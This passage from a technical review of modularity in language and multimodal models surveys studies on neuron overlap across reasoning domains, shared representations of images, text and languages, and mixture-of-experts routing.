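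| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When each task's list is extended to its most influential 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains share nearly as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only part of the 10.2% overlap. The neurons at the top of each list are specialised, while those further down increasingly serve several domains.

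### Circuits for grammar and for knowledge

This dependence on list length may explain why Hanna and colleagues found less separation. They started from a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues drew in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might have better functional competence if the two were separate, either by design (as in later models with experts trained to match brain networks) or through training.

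Hanna and colleagues studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that can do the task alone. To test a circuit, they gave every connection outside it the activations from the alternative input. If $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ the circuit's score and $m_\emptyset$ the score when everything comes from the alternative input, the circuit's faithfulness is

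$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

They selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, which removing neurons cannot show.

The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal and a functional task, so there was hardly a common "language" circuit. Near-duplicate tasks overlapped much more. For example, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country shared 43% of their connections. Every circuit included every feed-forward block in the model, but excluding these shared blocks only lowered the overall median from 11% to 10%.

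The formal overlap is 1.4 times the overlap across the divide, the same ratio that Han and colleagues found at the 5% threshold. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two groups counted different things in different models. But a circuit has to include everything needed for 85% of the performance, so it contains many of the less influential parts, and Han and colleagues also found a weaker division among those.

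The choice of tasks also matters. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test the same agreement between a word like "these" and its noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025) found that different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units. Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks were more varied.

Hanna and colleagues found more evidence of a division when they ran each task with another task's circuit and measured how much of the performance it recovered. The median was 11% between formal tasks and 14% between functional tasks, but only 1% and 5% in the two directions between the groups. All the formal tasks clustered together on this measure. Still, 11% recovery between formal tasks shows far less overlap than in the brain's language network, which handles grammar and word meaning in the same regions.

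### What a minimal pair leaves out

Any processing that is the same for both halves of a minimal pair gets a score of zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it. To solve "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals", a model has to process English number words. The alternative input changes only one number, so the neurons that process the wording behave almost the same in both versions and drop out of the list. In two of the physical tasks, the alternative changes only the question, for example from "easier to stack" to "harder", so neurons that respond identically to the bottle and the brick in both versions also score zero.

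The "language neurons" of Han and colleagues are a much narrower set than those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Han's neurons control the choice between "is" and "are", or between "gems" and "trees". This is probably why changing them lowers scores in the other domains by less than half a point, while removing the units that respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words makes every verbal task impossible. Both results can be true, and the second means that reasoning in these models still depends on language processing.

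The replacement test can similarly miss a neuron's role in a task. If a language neuron has the same activation on both versions of a sum, swapping in the alternative value changes nothing, whether or not the model needs that neuron to do the sum. Han and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test on Qwen2.5-32B with other kinds of ablation. When they set the neurons to zero, performance fell by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on tasks from other domains, so the effect was still selective.

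The losses were much smaller, however, when the experimenters merely removed the neurons. Zeroing the neurons for one physical task lowered scores on the other physical tasks by 3.7 points and on social tasks by 1.5. Setting neurons to their average activation lowered scores on the physical tasks by 1.8 points. The original replacement does more damage because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. The selected neurons can steer physical reasoning, but the models can mostly do without them, perhaps because other neurons compensate.

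### Vocabulary, prompts and a model that cannot reason

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so overlapping neurons could reflect the topic rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, ranging from counting shared words to using SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences. They used each measure to sort the tasks into four clusters, then scored how well the clusters matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

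Neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for SBERT, 0.36 for word embeddings, 0.12 for shared words and 0.04 for the model's own input embeddings. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after Han and colleagues controlled for each kind of similarity, though the effect was about a third as large when they controlled for SBERT similarity as when they controlled for the others.

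Prompt format is harder to dismiss, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a one-word answer, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The template could account for part of the overlap within physical reasoning and part of physical reasoning's relatively high overlap with other domains. Format can't explain everything, since arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words drew on the same neurons. Giving physical, social and formal questions the same template would show how much format matters.

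GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, was another control. It got both halves of a pair right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, where it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, and the standardised difference was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the standardised difference fell to nearly zero. The prompts covered the same topics for GPT-2 as for the large models, so topic alone doesn't produce the four clusters.

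The control is weaker evidence that modules accompany ability. If a model gives the same answer to both versions, there is little difference for attribution patching to measure, and the scores may be mostly noise. A better comparison would follow one model through training and check whether its neurons for physical reasoning separate from the rest as it learns the physical tasks.

The 0.78 is also limited because Han and colleagues chose the tasks to represent four domains and then asked for four clusters. They also acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. Tasks that fall between the domains would be a useful test. A word problem about the speed of a falling ball might use the formal neurons, the physical ones or both, and including many such tasks could turn the four clusters into a continuum.

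### A search without fixed domains

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not fix the domains in advance. They recorded how active every neuron in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) was on a varied set of instructions. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into $K$ groups and the instructions into $K$ matching groups at the same time. It looked for the sorting that maximises

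$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the instructions in their own group, and $B$ is high when the groups are similar in size. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises $\mathcal{L}$ most, then does the same for the instructions, and repeats until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the instructions that activated each group, and found that the groups matched recognisable skills. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 groups. With 10 groups, there was a single programming group. With 20, it split into more specialised ones, such as debugging and system programming. With only five, maths and code formed one group, which agrees with Han and colleagues' formal domain.

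These groups do not overlap because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group. The algorithm also selects for low activation between mismatched groups, which Yu and colleagues present as evidence of separation, so it would find some of this contrast even in random data. Running it on shuffled activations would show how much. The best independent evidence is that the average activity of each group predicted the category of a new instruction about 82% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 groups, compared with 79% for a standard clustering method.

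Yu and colleagues also did not remove any neurons, so they found which neurons are active together but not which ones a skill needs. Ablating each group and testing every skill would show whether the groups are modules.

### Interference as the explanation

Han and colleagues think interference produces the division. A brain might specialise to save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. A model does have to handle several kinds of information at once. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, it may need to parse the sentence, infer a motive and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons carried all of this, the signals could interfere with each other, and learning one skill could damage another.

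This hypothesis is reasonable, but Han and colleagues did not test it, and there are two reasons for caution. First, language models train with cross-entropy, and Bullinaria's smaller networks learned fastest with that error measure when they shared every hidden unit, despite the interference. Second, two functions can avoid interfering by using separable directions of the same neurons, as grammar and meaning appear to do in Saha and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 XL. Interference therefore explains why skills would separate, but not why they would end up in different neurons.

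Something else has to align skills with individual neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' networks used separate units for "what" and "where" only when training penalised activity and large weights. Developers commonly penalise large weights in language models too, so some of the same pressure may be present. Training matched language models with and without that penalty would show whether it helps align skills with neurons.

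An experiment could test which kind of interference causes the division. Researchers would train one model on texts that each need several kinds of reasoning and another on texts that each need only one, with the same total amount of each kind of reasoning. If collisions during processing cause the division, the first model should be more modular. If conflicting updates cause it, both models should divide, and the neurons that specialise should be those that updates from different domains pushed in opposite directions early in training.

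## Text, images and several languages in one model

Han and colleagues' language models kept grammar and arithmetic in largely different neurons, although both were presented as text. Inputs can also have the same meaning but different forms. A photograph of a cat and the English and Chinese words for it look nothing alike, but most of what a model needs to know about cats applies to all three. A network could give each kind of input its own region, or it could represent inputs with the same meaning together and learn each fact about cats only once.

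### How words and pixels become vectors

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to give such a model images. A vision encoder, a network normally trained beforehand, turns each small patch of the image into a vector. A simpler map then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. The language model receives a single sequence of vectors, some from patches and some from words, and learns to predict the next token of text.

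Other developers train one model on all types of data from the start, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training. Image patches and words appear in the same stream, and both affect the weights throughout training.

Researchers usually check whether photographs and words end up in the same region by computing the cosine similarity of their vectors. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

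This score is easy to misread. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first encodes the kind of input, with 3 for images and −3 for text, and the second encodes the meaning, with 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A photograph of a cat is then (3, 1), a photograph of a dog is (3, −1), the word "cat" is (−3, 1) and the word "dog" is (−3, −1). The two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the cat photograph and the word "cat" have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Images and text therefore look completely separate, even though the second neuron has the same value for a cat in both.

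But the cat photograph is still closer to "cat" than to "dog", which scores −1. If we subtract the average image from each photograph and the average word from each word, the photograph and the word for a cat both become (0, 1). A later layer that reads only the second neuron can apply one rule to both. Images and text can therefore be easy to tell apart and still share the directions that carry meaning.

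A network that keeps the data types apart would represent the photograph and the word along different directions in every layer. In a network with a shared region, the early layers would translate each input into common directions, the middle layers would work with those, and the last layers would convert the result into the form the output needs.

### The gap between images and text

The evidence for separation began with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs above that of mismatched ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that images and texts nevertheless occupied separate regions of the representation space. They called this the modality gap, a modality being a kind of data such as images, text or sound. *On the modality gap and the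 contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that models of this type often still have a pronounced gap.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The outputs of a randomly initialised network lie in a narrow cone, so the outputs of two networks start out in different places, and the matching procedure then keeps them some distance apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the proposed causes in an idealised experiment and still found a gap at the end of training, so it attributes the gap to the matching procedure itself. If that is right, the gap in CLIP is poor evidence that images and text need different representations. Closing the gap after training is not obviously useful, since *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts in which narrowing it could make the model perform worse.

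CLIP also consists of two networks, so it provides little evidence about what happens inside one. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the vectors that enter the language model in several combined systems. The average similarity was 0.21 between two vectors of the same kind and 0.02 between an image vector and a text vector. A linear readout told the two kinds apart without error.

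The separation between image and text vectors shrinks only slowly with depth. *Through the LENS* (2026) divided the activity of LLaVA, a language model with an attached vision encoder, into thousands of small regions and counted those that contained a real mixture of the two. The share was zero at layer 8, 0.6% at layer 16 and 5.7% at layer 29. The mixed regions grouped image patches with words about related things.

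*Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that in PaliGemma-3B, a smaller model, text vectors changed steadily from layer to layer while image vectors hardly changed. Copying early image vectors into the late layers left the model's output nearly unchanged. One likely reason is that the vision encoder had already done most of the image processing, so the language model had little to do except look up the information it needed.

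### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, argue that language models nevertheless bring different data types together by meaning. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines information from separate areas for sight, sound and so on. Plaut's object-naming network had a more gradual version of this arrangement, in which specialisation for each sense faded across one semantic layer.

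Their first test compares similarities instead of taking them at face value. An input should be closer to its counterpart in another data type than to a random example of that type. If $h$ is a layer's activity at the last token, the test for a sentence and its translation is

$$\cos(h_{\text{sentence}},\, h_{\text{translation}}) > \cos(h_{\text{sentence}},\, h_{\text{unrelated}})$$

This comparison matched the cat photograph with the word "cat", so a model can pass it even if there is a large gap.

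Wu and colleagues applied the test to 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models represented a sentence and its translation more similarly than two unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true of 1,000 photographs and their captions, and of sound clips and their labels, in models that handle those inputs.

Shared surface features could produce some of these matches, and two of the experiments control for that. In one, the sum "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to word sums with a different result, although the numbers being added differ. In the other, the researchers paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who did what, and swapped the two names in the description. Both versions of the description contained the same words, but the sentence was closer to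 the correct one. BLOOM, probably the weakest of the four models, barely beat chance in this second experiment.

The second test, the logit lens, asks which word a middle layer is closest to. A language model multiplies its final activity by a matrix $O$, which has one row per token, to get the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(O\,h_\ell)$$

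When Llama-3, which trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its activity from layer 17 to about layer 31 was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. It became closer to the Chinese word only at the end. In Baichuan-2, which trained mostly on Chinese, English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers, although translations still produced similar activity. So the shared region leans towards whichever language supplied most of the training data.

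The lens works less well for images. Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. At the best layers, the nearest word to an image patch was the right colour a little over 20% of the time, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

Similar activity might have no effect on the output, so Wu and colleagues also used English words to change the activity in the middle layers and observed how the models responded to other kinds of input.

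| Input | Change to the activity | Outcome at the most effective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+" | Shift from "three" towards "two" at the plus sign | Over 90% of 846 sums continued as in "4=1+2+1" |
| Python calls of the form "range(end)" | Shift from "end" towards "start" at the opening bracket | 67% of 159 calls became "range(0, end)" |
| Images with two colours | Replace the patches of one colour with the word for a third | Over 80% of 48 cases named the new colour and the untouched one |
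| Animal sounds | Shift from the animal's name towards another animal's | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" moved the expected way |

Adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" also made Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative, roughly as well as the equivalent Spanish and Chinese words did.

The sums are the most convincing case, because the models did more than repeat the inserted number. They added "+1" to make the equation true again, so the change had passed through the calculation. The image result is weaker. It shows that later layers can use a word vector in place of an image patch, which is not surprising in a model trained on so much text, but it doesn't show that the patches produce such vectors by themselves. A useful reverse experiment would remove the directions that images and words share and check whether the model gets worse at answering questions about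 both.

Wybitul and colleagues recorded the activity for a word such as "Jupiter" in one layer of Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, and then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its patches produced similar activity in that layer. If GPT-5, which had no part in making the image, recognised Jupiter in it, the representations of the word and the image must have had something visual in common. Even when the images were made using layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons and about half of the activities, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities.

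These figures depend on telling GPT-5 the category, which helps a lot when it only has to choose among four seasons. Without the hint, the results were reliable only for animals. Some of the images also contained the written name of the concept, so part of the alignment may be between words and pictures of words.

An early match does not contradict the gap at the entrance to the language model, because Wybitul and colleagues removed the activity that all images or all words share before comparing them, as in the two-neuron example. They subtracted the average activity for 100 ordinary words from each word's activity, and the activity for a plain grey image from each patch's. The match disappeared in Gemma's middle layers, where a hub ought to be strongest, but not in a second model, InternVL 3. The method can't prove that there is no alignment, since the search for an image may have failed.

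### A task learned from text and applied to images

Sharing a concept is useful mainly if the model can apply the same operation to it. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether models can do this with six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, an animal's Latin name or a food's colour.

Luo and colleagues gave a model five text examples, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens", and then a marker for the next answer. The model has to infer from the examples what kind of answer belongs there. The activity of one middle layer at that marker is called the task vector. They copied this vector and ran the model again on a picture, such as a country's flag or landmark, with no examples or instruction. In this second run, they replaced the activity at the same layer and marker with the copied vector. If the model then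 named the capital, an operation it had inferred from text had worked on an image.

The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | cannot use them |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% |
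| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

When the prompt contained the text examples, the models often just described the image. A single vector summarising those examples worked much better, so the models had extracted the task but failed to apply it to an image unless given the vector.

The text vector's advantage over image examples is less certain. In Idefics2, it comes almost entirely from one task, naming the young of an animal, where the text vector scored 62% and image examples 12%. On the other five tasks, they averaged 48% and 49%. In LLaVA, the text vector did no better than always giving the most common answer on two of the six tasks. The results still show that the vector transfers, since the models scored 0% or 1% without any examples.

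LLaVA and Idefics2 each began as a language model that had never processed an image. Luo and colleagues took the task vector from that original language model and inserted it into the combined model, where it scored 37% and 52%, slightly better than the combined model's own vector. Training on images had therefore left the operations learned from text in place, and the combined models could reuse them on images. Mantis-Fuyu's developers, by contrast, trained it on images and text together from the start, so the transfer doesn't depend on learning language first.

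In one layer of Idefics2, task vectors, which represent what to do with the inputs, grouped by task whether the examples were words or pictures. In the same layer, the vectors for the examples themselves still grouped by data type.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Languages are an easier case than images because they use the same vocabulary table and kind of sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese.

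Single neurons in a model that handles text, images and several languages respond to many unrelated things, so researchers first trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. The substitute has 30 million features, each of which is rarely active and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "large size" or "an opening quotation mark in French". The researchers then traced which features led to the model's answer.

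In English, French and Chinese, features for "opposite" and for "small" combined to activate features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the text and selected the output word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. This count slightly overstates how much the languages share, because it leaves out the language-specific features, and only 10 of the 27 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

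The interventions are better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the features for "opposite" and turned up features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

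The operation, the word it applies to and the language can therefore each change without disturbing the other two, which is one of the two marks of a module. These modules divide the work by role in the computation, much like the shared steps in Driscoll's recurrent networks, and the languages mostly share them. However, the replacement for "opposite" had to be set to about six times its natural strength, and the researchers note that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

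"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how widely features are shared across languages, using paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. It computed the Jaccard overlap of the features active in each pair of versions, with unrelated paragraphs as the baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that sharing grows with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

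English still had a special position. The shared features for "large" connected directly to the English word, while other languages relied more on language-specific features to produce their own words. This fits Wu's finding that the middle layers lean towards the dominant language, but it doesn't mean the model translates everything into English first.

Other studies of language models support the same conclusion. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found that the models used very similar features across languages, with language-specific steps at the output. *The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit in English and Chinese for grammatical processes that the two languages share.

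It is less clear whether images and words share individual neurons. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) looks for specialised neurons by asking for the same fact through text, an image or both, and listing the 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons that contribute most each time. As with Han and colleagues' lists, how separate these look will depend on their length. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared a text model for mathematics with a model that also takes images, and found that 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons active during reasoning (74.5%) were common to both. But both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so they may have inherited many of the same neurons from a common ancestor. The count also includes neurons that are active but not necessary.

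### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If a single model can easily share meanings between images and text, the reason may lie in the data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models and language models that had been trained separately. The larger the models were, the more closely the distances between items in one matched those in the other, so two pictures that were close together in the vision model tended to have captions that were close together in the language model. Huh and colleagues proposed that all such models are converging on one statistical description of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

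A common way to measure the alignment of a vision model and a language model is to compare them on a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers list the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model's. If four of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the picture scores 40%. The models' alignment is the average score over all pictures.

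Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, asked when such alignment appears and whether it goes with better performance. They made artificial data with two inputs that had some values in common, while each also had values the other lacked. The correct answer always depended on the same number of values, but they varied how many of those were shared. They trained a separate network on each input and compared the results.

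When the answer depended only on numbers the inputs shared, networks that performed better were more aligned. As more of the answer came from numbers that only one input had, the highest alignment any network reached fell. The correlation between alignment and performance also dropped towards zero, and in some runs became negative. Deeper networks performed better throughout, even where greater depth no longer increased alignment.

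The same happened with real data, though far from uniformly. For pictures of digits paired with recordings of the spoken digit, where both inputs carry the same information, the correlation between alignment and performance was 0.94 for the vision networks and 0.97 for the audio networks. When networks had to recognise emotions in videos, all the correlations were negative, between −0.15 and −0.37. On a sarcasm data set, however, most were positive, up to 0.53.

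Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also tested large models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels with noise. With 5% damage, better language models were more aligned with the vision models, but at 25% this relationship disappeared. This is a poorer test of their idea, because the damage removes information that the caption and picture share without adding information unique to either.

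Their artificial data show that a single network benefits from sharing representations only for what two kinds of data have in common. A caption, for example, rarely records the exact position of every leaf in a photograph. A network that handles both text and images well should therefore have partly overlapping representations, with more overlap for descriptions of objects than for fine visual detail.

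Later work also questions whether the convergence is as large as it looked. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), objects that larger models offer more room for accidental correlations, so part of the rise in alignment may be a rise in the chance level. The same problem arises when comparing lists of neurons without knowing how large the layer is.

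Models may also resemble one another because they learned from the same data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models and controlled how much their data and tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both models saw the same images, each with a coloured shape and a digit, and only the labels differed. Both kinds of overlap were associated with greater similarity, and combining them had the strongest effect. Since most large models learn from much the same web pages, some of their similarity may come from that shared data more than from the world it describes.

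*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) argues that all these studies mostly observe alignment without changing it. They also compare separate models. Even perfect convergence between a vision model and a language model would not show that one network trained on both images and text would merge their representations, although it would make merging easier.

### Images and text from the start

Most of the combined models in these experiments began as language models, so images had to fit into a space already organised by training on text. Training on both from the beginning removes language's head start. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on text, video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving around. The models learned to predict the next word and to generate images.

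Adding 520 billion tokens of visual data to 520 billion tokens of text barely changed how well the models predicted text. When the visual data was only video, the models predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a model trained only on text. Captioned images slightly worsened text prediction, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the unusual style of captions, not to the images.

The models generated better images when they also trained on more text. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of other data, even unlabeled video, answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions. In another set of models trained from scratch, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) found that learning from images improved spatial reasoning on text-only questions. The networks could therefore use some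 of what they learned from one kind of data on another.

Tong and colleagues' standard model already kept images and text partly apart, so its results alone don't show that the two do not interfere. Its attention heads served both, but each layer had one feed-forward block for text and another for images. Models with a single shared block did worse. Their perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, was 15.93, compared with 15.13 for separate blocks, and their score for generated images was 0.45, compared with 0.47. The version with separate blocks also had more weights in total, 2.3 billion against 1.5 billion, although each token used the same number in both. The gain could come from less interference or from the extra storage, and testing a shared-block model with 2.3 billion weights would help to tell which.

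*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports that text and images harmed each other in models of up to 8.3 billion parameters trained on text, images and sound, while sound had a negligible effect on either. This interference occurred even though the models were mixtures of experts, which can send different data to different subnetworks. Training can produce such a division by itself. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that many experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B process mainly image tokens or mainly text tokens.

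## Networks with separate experts built in

Tong and colleagues built in separate parts on a small scale by giving text and images their own feed-forward blocks. Developers of language models now do this on a much larger scale, and many current models have most of their weights in separate subnetworks. It is less clear whether those subnetworks do separate jobs, because developers adopted the design mainly to save computation.

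### Why developers split the feed-forward block

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A modern mixture of experts replaces this block with several, the experts, and adds a router, a small matrix of weights $W$ that scores the experts for each token. If $x$ is the token's vector, the layer computes

$$g(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }K} g_e(x)\,\text{FFN}_e(x)$$

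The softmax turns the scores into shares, as the gate did in the 1991 system of competing experts. That system ran every expert on every input, whereas a modern mixture of experts runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores, often just one.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, count about $4D^2$ weights in the attention part of a layer and $3D^2$ in the feed-forward block, where $D$ is the length of the token's vector, so an ordinary layer has $7D^2$. A layer with four feed-forward experts has $4D^2 + 4 \times 3D^2 = 16D^2$, more than twice as many, but each token still uses only $7D^2$ of them, so the computation per token is almost the same.

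This arithmetic doesn't require the experts to do different things. A router left alone tends to send every token to one expert, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. The penalty pushes the experts towards equal workloads, but not necessarily towards distinct functions. Some developers have replaced the learned router with a fixed hashing formula.

### Two halves with adjustable connections

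Béna and Goodman tested whether separate wiring produces separate functions in a setting that should favour it. Their network has two halves, each a fully connected recurrent network of 25 units. Each half receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether both are even, both are odd, or one is even and the other odd. So each half only has to recognise its own digit and receive one bit from the other half, indicating whether the other digit is even or odd.

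There are 625 possible connections from one half to the other, and the experimenters set the fraction $p$ that exists. The clustering score Q, which Clune and colleagues used on their evolved networks, then depends only on $p$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Q is 0 when all the connections exist and 0.5, its maximum for two equal halves, when none do.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

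- *Probing.* They trained a new network to recognise each digit from the activity of one half alone.
- *Ablation.* They trained a readout to recognise both digits from both halves, then blanked one half and measured the loss for each digit.
- *Correlation.* They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar the activity of a half remained.

They rescaled each measure so that 0 meant no link between a half and a digit and 1 meant a perfect link. A half's specialisation was the difference between its scores for the two digits. Suppose a probe identifies a half's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.33, and the half's specialisation is 0.61.

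Even when Q was above 0.4, the halves specialised only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only as Q came very close to its maximum. This is partly because Q changes little as the last connections between the halves are removed. With a tenth of these connections in place, Q is already 0.41, but about 62 remain in each direction to carry what could be a single bit. Cutting them to about 6 raises Q only to 0.49.

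Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When the experimenters made the two digits very likely to be the same, recognising one revealed a lot about the other, and the halves did not specialise. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set.

The halves also specialised more when they had fewer units, when there were fewer connections between them, or when their output had to pass through a narrow layer of five units. When both halves received both images, specialisation was much weaker overall, and it appeared only at about the size where one half alone was too small to recognise both digits.

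Specialisation also changed over time. Béna and Goodman measured it at every time step and found that it fell as soon as densely connected halves began to exchange signals. When the images were noisy, it kept falling because each step brought new information worth exchanging. When one digit appeared before the other, the half that had not yet received its digit began to encode the one already visible.

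These networks were tiny, and the measures would miss a specialised group of units spread over both halves. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that experts in a large model specialise just because they are separate. The experts all read from the same stream of activity and add their results back to it, much like the halves that shared inputs and outputs. The router can change this by sending pictures to some experts and words to others, which gives them separate inputs.

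### Experts for images and text

LIMoE, a Google model, was the first large mixture of experts for both images and text. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, 2022) trained it to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, but with one network instead of CLIP's two. The router received no labels marking tokens as image or text.

Experts for one kind of data emerged anyway, and at first this caused the layer to skip text tokens. Each expert has room for a fixed number of tokens, and the layer skips any that don't fit. In one version of LIMoE, an image had 196 tokens and its caption had 16, or about 7 tokens per expert if spread evenly over 32 experts. If all 16 caption tokens go to the same expert, and it has room only for its even share, the layer skips more than half of them. The usual penalty for uneven use barely rises when this happens, because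 captions make up so few of the tokens. Mustafa and colleagues found that a router could come within 0.5% of the best possible score on one such penalty by balancing the image tokens perfectly and skipping all the text.

Their remedy was to balance each kind of data separately, using entropy. The entropy $H$ of a token's routing shares is 0 if one expert has the whole share, and it is highest if all the experts have equal shares. For the $n$ tokens of one kind, with routing shares $g(x_i)$, they added two terms for training to minimise:

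$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H\big(g(x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = -H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i)\Big)$$

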